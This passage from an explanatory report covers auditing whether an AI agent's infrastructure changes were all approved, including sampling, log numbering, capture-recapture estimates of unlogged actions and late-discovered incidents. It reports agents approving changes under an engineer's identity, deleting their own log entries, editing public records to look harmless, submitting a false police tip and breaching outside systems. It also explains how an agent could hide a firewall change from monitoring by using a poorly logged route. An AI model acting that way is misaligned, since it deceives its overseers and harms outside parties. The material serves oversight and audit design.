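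Permissions need a similar history. If the agent had permission for an hour on 12 March to change the firewall, a list of users on 31 March wouldn't show it. Sathyanarayanan recommends studying the log of users added and removed during the period, along with any changes to the review rules.

### What CC8.1 requires

SOC 2 auditors judge a company against the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The change-management criterion, CC8.1, requires a company to authorize, design, document, test, approve and implement "changes to infrastructure, data, software, and procedures" to meet its objectives.

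The criterion has a list of "points of focus" that describe good practice. These include authorizing a change before development; tracking, testing and approving it before it goes live; keeping a baseline configuration; and having a process for urgent changes. The AICPA doesn't require an assessment of every point. A 2022 update revised the points of focus but not the criteria, according to Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*.

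CC8.1 covers a company's process, so meeting it doesn't prove Calder's claim. The criterion and its points of focus don't mention matching every change to an approval. Manji notes that they don't require a second person to approve a change either, and that the firm chose this rule as its own evidence. AICPA expects controls to give "reasonable assurance" that a company will meet its objectives, which leaves room for some failures. A type 2 SOC 2 report, unlike a type 1, gives an opinion on whether the controls worked in practice. It covers a stated period and describes the auditor's tests.

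A customer who receives Calder's type 2 report should check where the list of changes in those tests came from, how many changes the auditor examined, and which changes were in scope. Manji expects the auditor to test only changes that reached the live product, which would leave out the six merges that an agent made on outdated approvals.

Some rules more directly require a search for unauthorized changes. Unified Compliance, which catalogs such rules, quotes a North American power grid standard that requires operators to check for changes to their baseline configuration at least every 35 days. They must document and investigate any unauthorized change they detect.

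### What a clean sample of 60 shows

Auditors often test a random sample of changes instead of the whole list. GAO considers approvals in a change-management process suitable for sampling. The auditor first decides what counts as a deviation and what rate of deviations is tolerable. For a control that operates once a week, GAO suggests testing five to nine of the year's 52 occurrences.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the changes on a long list lack a valid approval. Each change picked at random has a probability of $1-p$ of being properly approved, so the probability of finding no exceptions among $n$ changes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

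$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 60$, the limit is about 4.9%. If more than 4.9% of the changes lacked approval, a clean sample of 60 would occur less than one time in 20. The formula slightly overstates the limit for Calder, because 60 is a large share of its 200 changes. An exact calculation for 200 changes gives an upper limit of eight unapproved changes, or 4%, so a clean sample would be consistent with anywhere from zero to eight.

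The limit applies only to changes on the list. An unlisted change can't be sampled, so if CloudTrail had missed 50 firewall changes, the formula would still give 4.9%.

Sampling is also poor at finding a few violations. A random sample of 60 from Calder's 200 changes would have a 34% chance of including none of the three repeats. Even if it included one, the auditor might pass it, because the approval covers the rule and was still valid. The auditor would find the problem only by seeing that another change had already used the approval. If each repeat reused a different approval and the auditor compared only the changes in the sample, the chance of catching at least one would be about 24%. If the list contained only one bad change, the auditor would have to examine 190 of the 200 to have a 95% chance of including it.

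A program can check all 200 with little extra effort. PCAOB lists automated procedures as one case where auditors might examine every item, and GAO lists the ability to do so as an advantage of automated tools. Manji's program needed roughly a thousand read-only requests to check 786 pull requests, few enough that it could run on a schedule.

The program can be wrong too, and GAO tells auditors to verify that such a tool's results are complete and accurate. Calder could test its program on a copy of the March records by deleting a few approvals, altering a port number and adding a second use of an approval, then checking that the program reports each discrepancy.

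Sampling is still useful for questions that a program can't settle. An auditor could pick some of the exempt changes at random and ask the engineers what the emergency was, or read the gateway's raw log for some of the matched pairs to see whether the conversion to a common format changed anything.

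## Estimating the actions that no log recorded

Reconciliation can't reveal a change that appears in none of Calder's records, but Calder can try to find out how many such changes there were. It can number the agent's actions and look for missing numbers, or compare several incomplete logs and estimate how many changes they all missed.

### Numbering every action

Suppose the gateway gives each command the next number before sending it, and CloudTrail records that number with the request. If CloudTrail has commands 41, 42 and 44, it has lost command 43. The number has to be assigned to the command because if CloudTrail numbered its own log entries, a skipped entry would leave no gap.

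*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) describes a standard way to number messages in syslog, a common system for sending logs between machines. The sender periodically transmits a signed block with the hashes of recent messages and the number of the first one. A reader can use these blocks to put the messages in order and see which numbers have no message. The reader can also detect a missing signed block from later blocks.

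A missing number doesn't always mean a missing action. The database PostgreSQL gives out a number before an operation succeeds or fails, and doesn't reuse the number if the operation fails, according to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*. If the database crashes at the wrong moment, it may also lose its record of a number it gave out and issue that number again. Calder's gateway should therefore save each number before sending the command, and record how each command ended.

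Lost final records are harder to notice. If the numbers stop at 40, the agent may have taken 40 actions, or it may have taken 45 and the log lost the last five. A regular message that gives the next number, even when nothing has happened, solves this. A data feed from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sends one every five seconds when there are no updates. A reader who has message 40 and then learns that the next number is 46 knows that five messages are missing. Similarly, CloudTrail delivers a summary file every hour even if the account was idle, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. This lets an auditor tell a quiet hour from one with missing logs.

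Without such messages, Calder would have to estimate how many records it lost at the end. If each record has the same independent chance $q$ of getting lost, the expected number lost after the last surviving record is

$$q + q^2 + q^3 + \cdots = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the chance is 20%, this is a quarter of a record. But if the log failed after action 40 and never recovered, the true number could be anything.

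Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a counter with a correction for lost final records. A program deleted log entries from recorded agent sessions with a known number of actions, and each trial produced a 95% interval for the total. When the program deleted entries one at a time, the interval contained the true number in 94.4% of trials, close to the intended 95%. When it deleted 12 consecutive actions together, as an outage might, the interval never contained the true number. When all of a session's logs shared the same rate of loss, which varied between sessions, the interval contained the true number in 48.0% of trials.

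The counter also failed when 5% of the actions bypassed the gateway: its intervals contained the true value only 0.2% of the time. These actions were never numbered, so they left no gap in the sequence. An example would be a firewall rule that Calder's agent added with a leftover key. The counter works well if every action passes through one trusted component, but Calder can't assume that, because it is trying to find out whether the agent bypassed the gateway.

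### Counting with two incomplete lists

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch another batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. The method also works with two incomplete lists of the same things.

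Suppose Calder's agent spends a day working on many systems, and Calder has two lists of its actions. One list comes from telemetry, the reports that software sends about its own activity as it runs, and lacks the actions from periods when reports were lost. The other comes from the end state, the condition of the systems after the work, and lacks anything the agent later undid or overwrote.

| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
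|---|---|---|
| **In telemetry** | 180 | 100 |
| **Not in telemetry** | 20 | ? |

The end state shows 200 actions, and telemetry caught 180 of them, or 90%. If telemetry also caught 90% of the actions that the end state doesn't show, then the 100 it caught are 90% of about 111. That leaves 11 in neither list:

$$\frac{20 \times 100}{180} \approx 11$$

The two lists contain 280 and 200 actions, with 180 on both, so together they contain 300 different actions. Multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of about 311 ($280 \times 200 / 180$), which suggests that about 11 actions are on neither list.

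With slightly different luck, telemetry might have caught a few more or fewer of the actions, so the estimate needs an interval. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give a version of the formula with less bias when counts are small, along with its variance. If $b$ is the number in both lists, and $t$ and $e$ are the numbers only in telemetry and only in the end state, then

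$$\hat N = \frac{(b+t+1)(b+e+1)}{b+1} - 1, \qquad \text{Var} = \frac{(b+t+1)(b+e+1)\,t\,e}{(b+1)^2(b+2)}$$

For Calder this again gives 311, with a standard error of 4.4. A simple 95% interval runs from about 303 to 320, so between 3 and 20 actions are missing from both lists.

This interval allows only for chance. The method also needs several things to be true, which Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, sets out. For Calder they would be:

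- Both lists cover the same actions over the same period.
- Whether one list contains an action doesn't affect the chance that the other does.
- In at least one list, every action has the same chance of appearing. Chances can vary in both lists if they vary in unrelated ways.
- Neither list contains duplicates or anything that the agent didn't do.
- Calder can tell exactly which entries in the two lists are the same action.

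### If both lists miss the same actions

The 90% came from actions that the end state shows, but Calder applied it to actions that the end state doesn't show. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, measure how wrong this could be with an odds ratio. Among actions that the end state shows, the odds that telemetry has one are 180 to 20, or 9 to 1. The odds ratio compares these with the odds among actions that the end state doesn't show. If the two lists are independent, it is 1. In general,

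$$\text{actions in neither list} = \text{odds ratio} \times \frac{20 \times 100}{180}$$

| Odds ratio | Share telemetry caught of actions not in the end state | Actions in neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 6 | 306 |
| 1 | 90% | 11 | 311 |
| 2 | 82% | 22 | 322 |
| 5 | 64% | 56 | 356 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that both lists tend to miss the same things, so the usual estimate is too low. Sun and colleagues mention death certificates and hospital records, which are both more likely to include severe cases of an illness. The lists overlap heavily and seem nearly complete, but mild cases are missing from both. But lists from clinics in different neighborhoods share few patients, so the estimate is too high.

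Calder can't tell from the two lists which row of the table is right, because every row fits the counts of 180, 100 and 20 perfectly. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains that this is a general problem with the method, since different assumptions can fit the same data equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. A third list helps by letting the model allow for dependence between pairs of lists, but the model still needs an untestable assumption about how all three relate. The paper recommends giving no estimate if nobody can justify an assumption from knowledge of how the lists came about.

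As a compromise, Sun and colleagues propose assuming a range for the odds ratio. If Calder could justify a range of 0.5 to 2, it could report a total between 306 and 322, widened somewhat to allow for chance.

Another solution is to make one of the lists a random sample. To estimate how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had a recurrence, Doerfler and colleagues compared hospitals' reports with a random sample of 200 patients whose medical records reviewers had checked. Because the sample was random, whether a patient was in it couldn't depend on the hospitals' reports. This method requires a full list to draw from. Calder has no full list of actions, but it might have a full list of the agent's sessions. It could pick some sessions at random, record them much more thoroughly, and count how many of the recorded actions were missing from its ordinary logs. This would still miss any actions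 that the thorough recording missed.

### Theodoro's live test

Theodoro ran five studies to learn when capture-recapture can count an agent's missing actions, and published the results in November 2026. Theodoro preregistered the studies, fixing the methods and the standard for success before the main runs. The standard in each study was interval coverage of at least 90%.

In the first four studies, an agent worked through queues of tickets about customer orders or computer infrastructure. Three logs recorded its actions: the harness's log, the gateway's log, and a record of what had changed in the system by the end, including outgoing mail. A separate ledger held the true number of actions, and the estimates never used it. The logs were complete, so Theodoro simulated losses by deleting entries.

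The fifth study used real telemetry losses. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, one through a gateway and the other directly, and shared no counter. The programs' own reports and the receiving servers' access logs each passed through a separate relay. In the main test, a script killed both relays partway through a run and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run lasted about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions. On average, 6.8% of the actions were missing from every log, counting the end state as a log.

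Theodoro combined the telemetry into one list, compared it with the end state, and estimated how many actions were missing, as in Calder's example. The estimate had a wider interval than usual because an outage removes many records at once. The program set the width by measuring how much the pattern of missing records varied between sessions.

The interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. The standard required coverage of at least 90% after allowing for chance, and the study met it with a lower limit of 94.4%. Theodoro had predicted in the registration that the study would fall short. The estimate was typically within four actions of the true number, whereas a count of the different actions in all the logs was typically 22 too low. A standard capture-recapture interval, which is narrower, contained the true number in 250 runs, so the extra width improved coverage.

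Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 under rules set in advance, mostly because the test equipment ran late. If those 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, or 89.7%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could then be from 85.7% to 92.6%, and the study would not have shown that the method meets its standard.

The exclusions were probably harmless. The power log shows that most of the excluded runs happened around when the laptop went to sleep or while its battery was low. None broke either of the two rules that a severe loss of logs could have triggered. Twenty of the 23 left full records, and the interval contained the true number in 19 of those. If the other three count as failures, the interval contained the true number in 288 of all 300 runs. Theodoro did this calculation after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned test.

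More seriously, the runs reused the same 216 recorded sessions, so the 277 results aren't fully independent. Theodoro's best estimate of this effect lowers the limit from 94.4% to 91.5%, but the estimate is so imprecise that the limit could be below 90%.

The end state was essential. When Theodoro compared the two kinds of telemetry without it, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. Both relays failed together, so both kinds of telemetry lost many of the same actions, and their large overlap made them look nearly complete. Telemetry whose relays fail at different times might give better estimates, but Theodoro didn't test this.

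The live study ran on one test rig, with one layout and one pattern of outage in the main test. The programs replayed old sessions, so no agent could react to a lost reply. Theodoro also designed the tasks so that the end state hid about two fifths of the actions, and chose the estimation method after a pilot on the same rig. The result shows the method can work with real losses, but Calder can't assume it would get 97% from its own systems.

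### Failures that the interval doesn't reveal

In the simulated studies, interval coverage sometimes fell far below 90% with no warning in the estimate:

| Problem | Interval coverage | Without the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Matching customer-order records by what each action did | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Matching infrastructure records the same way | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| A batch tool whose actions no log lists separately | 75.9% | 94.6% |
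| A log that loses all of a script's entries together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| A fifth more loss among actions missing from the end state | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |

Theodoro had not planned the last two comparisons in advance.

Inexact matching changes the estimate because it changes the overlap between the lists. If Calder's matching program fails to recognize 10 of the 180 actions that are in both lists, the lists still have 280 and 200 entries, but the overlap falls to 170 and the estimated total rises from 311 to 329. If the program instead wrongly matches 10 entries in one list to different actions in the other, the overlap rises to 190 and the estimate falls to 295, which is less than the 300 distinct actions the lists contain.

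Infrastructure work is probably more vulnerable to this because it is repetitive. Three restarts of the same server, for example, look identical. An exact identifier fixes the problem, but only if every list contains it. In Theodoro's infrastructure test, matching the harness and gateway logs by identifier raised interval coverage to only 85.9%, because the end state had no identifiers. Calder could identify firewall rules by the number that its gateway writes into each rule's description. In the live study, few actions were alike, and matching without identifiers succeeded in as many runs as matching with them.

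Identifiers don't help if the entries are false. When Theodoro duplicated 5% of the entries in all three logs, interval coverage fell to 9.4%. Forging 5% reduced it to zero.

Organizations that can't match records exactly can try to correct the estimate. Račinskij suggests rechecking a random sample of records by hand to estimate how many matches the program missed or made wrongly, then adjusting the overlap. In simulations, this almost eliminated the bias from matching errors, which had been up to 4.5% of the total, but the standard error was two to three times as large as with perfect matching. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) avoids the manual work by modeling how many matches each record has.

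A batch tool, which runs many operations from one script, causes a different problem. Theodoro gave the agent such a tool, and the agent used it for 86% of its actions. The harness and gateway each logged a whole script as one call, so the individual actions could be seen only in the end state. A second model used the tool for 97% of its actions, and interval coverage was only 20%.

The estimate showed missing actions in 99.5% of the trials with the batch tool and in every trial without it, so an auditor couldn't have inferred from missing actions alone that a whole route was invisible.

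Giving each scripted action its own log entry raised interval coverage to 94.9% when logs lost entries one at a time. Coverage was poor when a log lost all of a script's entries together, even though each action had its own entry.

The most worrying failure occurred when the logs were slightly more likely to lose actions that the end state also missed. For example, Calder's agent might briefly open a port and then close it, leaving nothing in the end state. If telemetry also loses such short actions more often than others, they are more likely to be missing from both lists. In Theodoro's simulation, losing these actions 10% more often than others cut interval coverage to 64.7%, and losing them 20% more often cut it to 18.7%, while the intervals barely widened. When they were lost 80% more often, coverage recovered to 90.7%, but only because the average interval was about 1,900 actions wide,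 compared with 39 normally.

Losing 12 actions in one outage provides less information about a log's reliability than losing 12 at unrelated times. The usual formula treats the two cases the same, so its interval is too narrow. In a separate set of trials, a wider interval like the one in the live study raised coverage from 56.6% to 95.2%. But when all three logs of a session shared the same rate of loss, coverage was only 49.5% for the customer-order tasks and 17.4% for the infrastructure tasks, even with the wider interval.

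### Six conditions to check before estimating

Theodoro concludes that the estimate is reliable only under six conditions, which an organization has to check by examining how its systems work:

| Condition | What Calder should check |
|---|---|
| No trusted counter is available | Whether one component already numbers every action. If so, Calder should use that count instead |
| Records match exactly | Who writes the identifier, whether the agent can change it, and which logs include it |
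| At least two logs list each action on every route, and neither loses a batch together | Whether scripts and bulk commands produce one entry per action, and how those entries travel |
| One log is of a different kind | Whether a single failure could damage every log |
| That log shows the actions the others lose as often as it shows the rest | Which actions leave no lasting effect, and whether outages tend to coincide with them |
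| The interval allows for loss in blocks | Whether the formula takes outages into account |

The live study's main test appears to have met all six together, so it can't show how much each one matters. For example, it had no batch tool, so it couldn't test what happens when a whole script is missing from a log.

Theodoro provides a program that checks part of this from a description of an organization's logs. It can confirm that each route has at least two logs and that they don't all arrive through the same pipeline. It can't verify that the description is accurate and includes every route, or that the logs lose records independently.

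The fifth condition is probably the hardest to check. In the live study, the end state showed only 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session, compared with 81% of those from the last fifth. The early figure was low because the agent often overwrote its early work. An outage at the start of every session would therefore have removed mostly actions the end state also lacked. Theodoro calculates that the estimate would then have been too low by about 0.3 actions for each action telemetry lost.

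The sessions' different start times prevented this, because an outage hit some sessions near the beginning and others near the end. Over all 277 runs, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that telemetry lost and 60.4% of the rest. If Calder starts all its agents at 9:00 and its log relay is unreliable for the first few minutes, it won't have this protection.

### Using the estimate in a reconciliation

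The estimate shows Calder roughly how many actions its reconciliation left out. If 11 of about 311 actions are missing, Calder might look for a brief outage. If 150 are missing, there is little point in checking approvals until somebody fixes the logs. Calder could also repeat the estimate each month and investigate if it suddenly rises.

The estimate can't identify the missing actions or show whether anyone authorized them. All 11 might have had valid approvals, so the estimate doesn't contradict the claim that every change was authorized. But Calder shouldn't assume the missing actions were approved as often as the logged ones, because whatever kept an action out of the logs may also have kept it from going through approval.

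The estimate can sometimes suggest that some actions had no approval. Suppose all of Calder's 311 actions needed single-use approvals, the approval records are complete, and the reconciliation leaves two approvals unused. Then at most two of the missing actions can have been approved. If at least three are missing, as the interval of 303 to 320 suggests, at least one had no approval. This would be a good reason to investigate but wouldn't prove a violation, because the interval depends on an assumption that Calder can't test.

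An estimate of zero doesn't prove that the logs are complete. If the end state contains nothing that telemetry lacks, the formula multiplies by zero and gives an estimate of no missing actions. This happened in three of the live runs, and actions were missing in at least two of them. The method also can't count an action that had no chance of appearing in any list, such as a change to a system that none of Calder's logs cover.

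The live study didn't test deliberate concealment, since none of its programs tried to delete or falsify a record. In one of the earlier studies, Theodoro told an agent how the method counted its actions and asked it to make the count too low. When the logs lost each script's entries together, interval coverage was 61.0%, compared with 94.0% when they lost entries one at a time. But the agent found no way to act other than the batch tool it already had. Theodoro considers this a weak test because the agent had only one session and didn't know which route the logs handled badly.

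A more capable agent could keep a change off both of Calder's lists. Theodoro cites an experiment in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked, and sometimes unasked when it increased their reward. An agent that wanted to hide a firewall change could open the port by a route with poor logging, use it, and close it before anyone recorded the end state. If the agent did this 50 times, the counts would still be 180, 100 and 20, and Calder would still estimate that 11 actions were missing.

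## Gaps that appear only after the fact

Suppose a parts supplier contacts Calder in June about an order that Calder's agent placed on the supplier's website on 12 March without approval. None of Calder's logs covered that website, so neither the reconciliation nor a statistical estimate of missing actions could have revealed the order. If Calder's claim for March covered orders as well as firewall changes, Calder has to revise the verdict it gave in April.

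### Five kinds of late discovery

| What Calder learns later | Example | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed something in another organization's system | The order on the supplier's website | The supplier's order history, or a transcript of the agent's session |
| A record arrived after the comparison | Amazon delivers the entry for a firewall change two days late | The late entry itself |
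| An approval came from the wrong identity | The agent pressed Approve in the engineer's browser | The session transcript, or sign-in records from the engineer's device |
| A log was losing entries | The gateway's log dropped an hour of commands | A gap in the command numbers, or a second log of the same commands |
| Nobody had listed one of the routes | A certain kind of support ticket triggers a firewall update | The log of the system that changed |

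An order in another company's system is hard for either company to identify as an AI agent's. The supplier knows that the order arrived but may not know that an agent sent it. Calder could find the order in the agent's transcripts, but only if it keeps them and somebody searches them.

A late record can improve a verdict as well as worsen it. If the approval service exports an approval two days late, the engineer may still have issued it before the change. The verdict depends on the time of issue, which Calder can prove if another party received the approval's hash at that time.

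Repeating the comparison won't expose an approval from the wrong identity, because every field still matches. Manji could tell that agents had submitted approvals under Manji's name only because the session transcripts were still on Manji's computer. If Calder finds one such approval, it should doubt every approval from that engineer's account since the agent first had access to her browser.

If the list of changes is later found to have lost entries, a verdict of SUPPORTED becomes UNDECIDABLE. If the approval log lost entries, a verdict of CONTRADICTED may also become UNDECIDABLE, because the change that seemed to have no approval may have had one.

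If an unlisted route is found, any earlier argument that every route passed through the gateway is wrong from the day that route opened, though the finding doesn't show that the agent used it. But if Calder has a complete list of firewall changes, and each one went through the gateway with a valid approval, the verdicts for those months can stand.

### How long a gap can stay hidden

Suppose Calder compares its records at regular intervals of length $T$, and each record takes a time $d$ to arrive. Calder can't find a change until its record arrives, and then has to wait for the next comparison. If changes happen at random times, that wait is equally likely to be any length from 0 to $T$, so it averages $T/2$. The time from the change to its discovery is therefore

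$$\text{average} = \frac{T}{2} + d, \qquad \text{maximum} = T + d$$

With daily comparisons and records that take 15 minutes to arrive, Calder finds an unapproved change after 12 hours and 15 minutes on average, and after 24 hours and 15 minutes at most. More frequent comparisons help a lot at first, then very little:

| Comparison every | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 h 15 min | 24 h 15 min |
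| 1 hour | 45 min | 1 h 15 min |
| 5 minutes | 17.5 min | 20 min |

If arrival times vary, Calder should use the average $d$ for the average delay and the longest $d$ for the maximum. It also has to add the time until somebody reads the results, which could be two days over a weekend.

A badly chosen date range can cause a change never to be checked. Suppose the comparison runs at midnight and examines every entry dated the day that has just ended. The entry for a change at 23:50 arrives at 00:05, after the comparison. The following night's comparison examines only entries with the new date, so no comparison includes the change. Calder can avoid this by selecting the entries that have arrived since the last comparison, whatever their dates.

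The formula applies only if a record exists, is included in the comparison and would fail it. The supplier had a record of the agent's order, but Calder's comparison never included it, so Calder wouldn't have found the order any sooner by comparing its own records every minute.

### Three incidents from the summer of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported one long delay in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report covers four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a made-up tip.

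According to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip arrived at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. Anthropic's report dates the notification to 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) cites press accounts that the company notified the police on the 7th and met them on the 8th, which may explain the difference.

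Anthropic and the police had both held a record of the tip since July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs. The police then found it in their website's tip records, marked as spam, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Claude had left the name and contact fields empty, so the police had little reason to connect the tip with Anthropic. Anthropic could have made that connection but hadn't yet found the entry.

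A daily comparison could have cut the 72 days to about one, but only with a suitable policy. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The company said these instructions "did not rule out form submissions," so a program that checked Claude's actions against them might have allowed the tip.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed its incident much sooner. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team received an alert on the morning of 28 July about unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

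AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated scans and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, all between 25 and 28 July, so the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three days. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The investigators needed the transcripts to learn what the agents had done.

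People outside AISI had also seen some of this activity, and one of the project's maintainers refused the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A record on another company's platform is therefore not independent if the agent's account can edit it. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

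OpenAI's agents allegedly accessed systems without permission at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test around the time of the police tip. iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a report on 28 July that OpenAI didn't notice the hacking for a week, until well after the threat was over. If that is right, somebody else contained the threat before OpenAI knew. But the report relies on unnamed sources, so the one-week delay is less certain than AISI's dates.

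The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had breached three organizations without the company's knowledge, the earliest in April, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts showed a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

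Most of these dates come from organizations investigating their own tests. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a group that works on AI oversight, praised Anthropic for disclosing the October cases but said the cases showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four breaches. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI also plans a review by METR.

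### Emergency access and late approval

Sometimes an organization knows at the time that a change has no prior approval. Suppose Calder's approval service fails at 2:00 one night in May, while an attacker is guessing passwords through an open port. The duty engineer switches the gateway to an emergency mode that lets the agent change the firewall without a stored approval. The agent closes the port at 2:10, and the engineer's manager reviews and accepts the change at 9:00.

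The manager's approval came almost seven hours after the change, so it doesn't support the claim that every change had prior approval. The change can still be a properly documented exception if Calder's policy already described the emergency mode, including who could start it, for what reasons and for how long. The manager's entry should show its real time, 9:00, record that the agent acted at 2:10 without an approval for that change, and give the reason. The change stays on the list of exceptions permanently, even if it was sensible.

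If the manager instead dates the approval 2:05, the record is false. A less obvious mistake is to enter the right time but let the matching program count the late approval as an ordinary one. The emergency would then disappear from the totals, and a reader would think that every change in May had gone through the normal process.

Calder could make a weaker claim that allows for emergencies. Let $P(c)$ mean that change $c$ had a valid prior approval, and $E(c)$ that it happened under the emergency procedure. If $t_c$ is the time of the change and $t_r$ the time of its review, the claim could be

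$$\forall c: \; P(c) \;\vee\; \big(E(c) \wedge t_c < t_r \le t_c + 24\text{ hours}\big)$$

As with any claim, Calder has to choose this version before it reads the records.

When the engineer started the emergency mode at 2:05, she authorized in advance any firewall change the agent might make while the mode was on. If the policy counts that as approval, the original claim can be true for May, but it is a much weaker assurance for that period. Reporting emergency changes separately makes this clearer to a customer.

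Only people should be able to start the emergency mode, or the agent could use it to avoid approval. Someone who reviews a change afterwards is in a weaker position than someone who approves it beforehand, because rejecting it means undoing something that may already be working. Calder should therefore choose a reviewer who didn't start the emergency mode, and track how many emergency changes are made and how many of them are rejected. It should also check that the reviews happen, since some of the merges that broke the rule at Manji's firm were never reviewed.

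### After a discovery

When the supplier's message arrives in June, Calder should save copies of the relevant records before cleanup starts. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there. Removing it protects other users, but an investigator may later need to see what was removed.

Calder also has to close the route, which can take more than removing the reported item. SANS, a security training organization, describes how CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, responded when the security journalist Krebs told it about secrets in a public code repository. CISA took the repository down and revoked access for the contractor's employee who was responsible. It then replaced all the credentials associated with that employee, since anyone who had copied them could still have used them. It also restricted uploads to public repositories to make the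 mistake harder to repeat.

A company can respond quickly to a gap that it was slow to detect. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few workers at its data-labelling suppliers were using models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but the access had been open for several weeks. Customers reading an incident report should look for both how long the gap was open and how long containment took.

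The next step is to search for similar cases. After Anthropic found the fourth breach, it widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is a useful but weak test of the search. If a search finds each incident with probability $p$, it finds all four with probability $p^4$. When $p$ is 47%, that is about 5%, so a search that misses about half of all incidents could plausibly have found these four. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the search, which probably made them easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

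A model used as the reviewer can also be misled by the agent's explanation. When Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitor missed the most worrying of the breaches. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. A search should therefore start from what the agent did to other systems, as Anthropic's first scan partly did, rather than from the agent's explanation.

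A search for one kind of violation also doesn't rule out others. On 9 September, Anthropic published the results of its wider search, which found "no other cases of similar or worse severity". It found the police tip 19 days later. The two findings are consistent because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than the breaches, but the first finding didn't mean that there were no other cases.

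Calder then has to reopen the verdicts that the discovery affects, starting from the earliest date the flaw might have existed. Suppose it finds in June that the agent has been able to read a leftover firewall key since 10 January. If CloudTrail's list of changes is complete, Calder can search it for uses of the key and keep the verdict for any month in which nobody used the key. If the list isn't complete, every verdict of SUPPORTED since January becomes UNDECIDABLE.

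When a verdict changes, the old one should stay on file beside the new one and the evidence that changed it. Anthropic did something similar. In July, it wrote that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because it believed it was in a simulation, and described the breaches as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Both accounts are public and dated, so readers can see what changed.

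None of this is possible if the records no longer exist. Calder should keep them for at least

$$\text{longest expected time to discovery} + \text{time needed to investigate}$$

For a discovery like the police tip, which came after 72 days, Amazon's 90-day history would have left investigators only 18 days to copy the entry before it expired. For the January breach, the history would have been gone for months. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behavior, but it can audit only the tests whose transcripts it kept.

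Calder should keep approvals, changes and session transcripts for the same length of time. If it kept changes for a year but approvals for only 90 days, an auditor who went back to January's changes in June would find no approvals and could not tell whether the changes had ever been approved.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Reconciliation can prevent harm only if Calder finds the change and undoes it in time. Let $h$ be the time between a change and the harm it causes, and $u$ the time it takes to undo the change. To be sure of preventing the harm, Calder needs

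$$T + d + u < h$$

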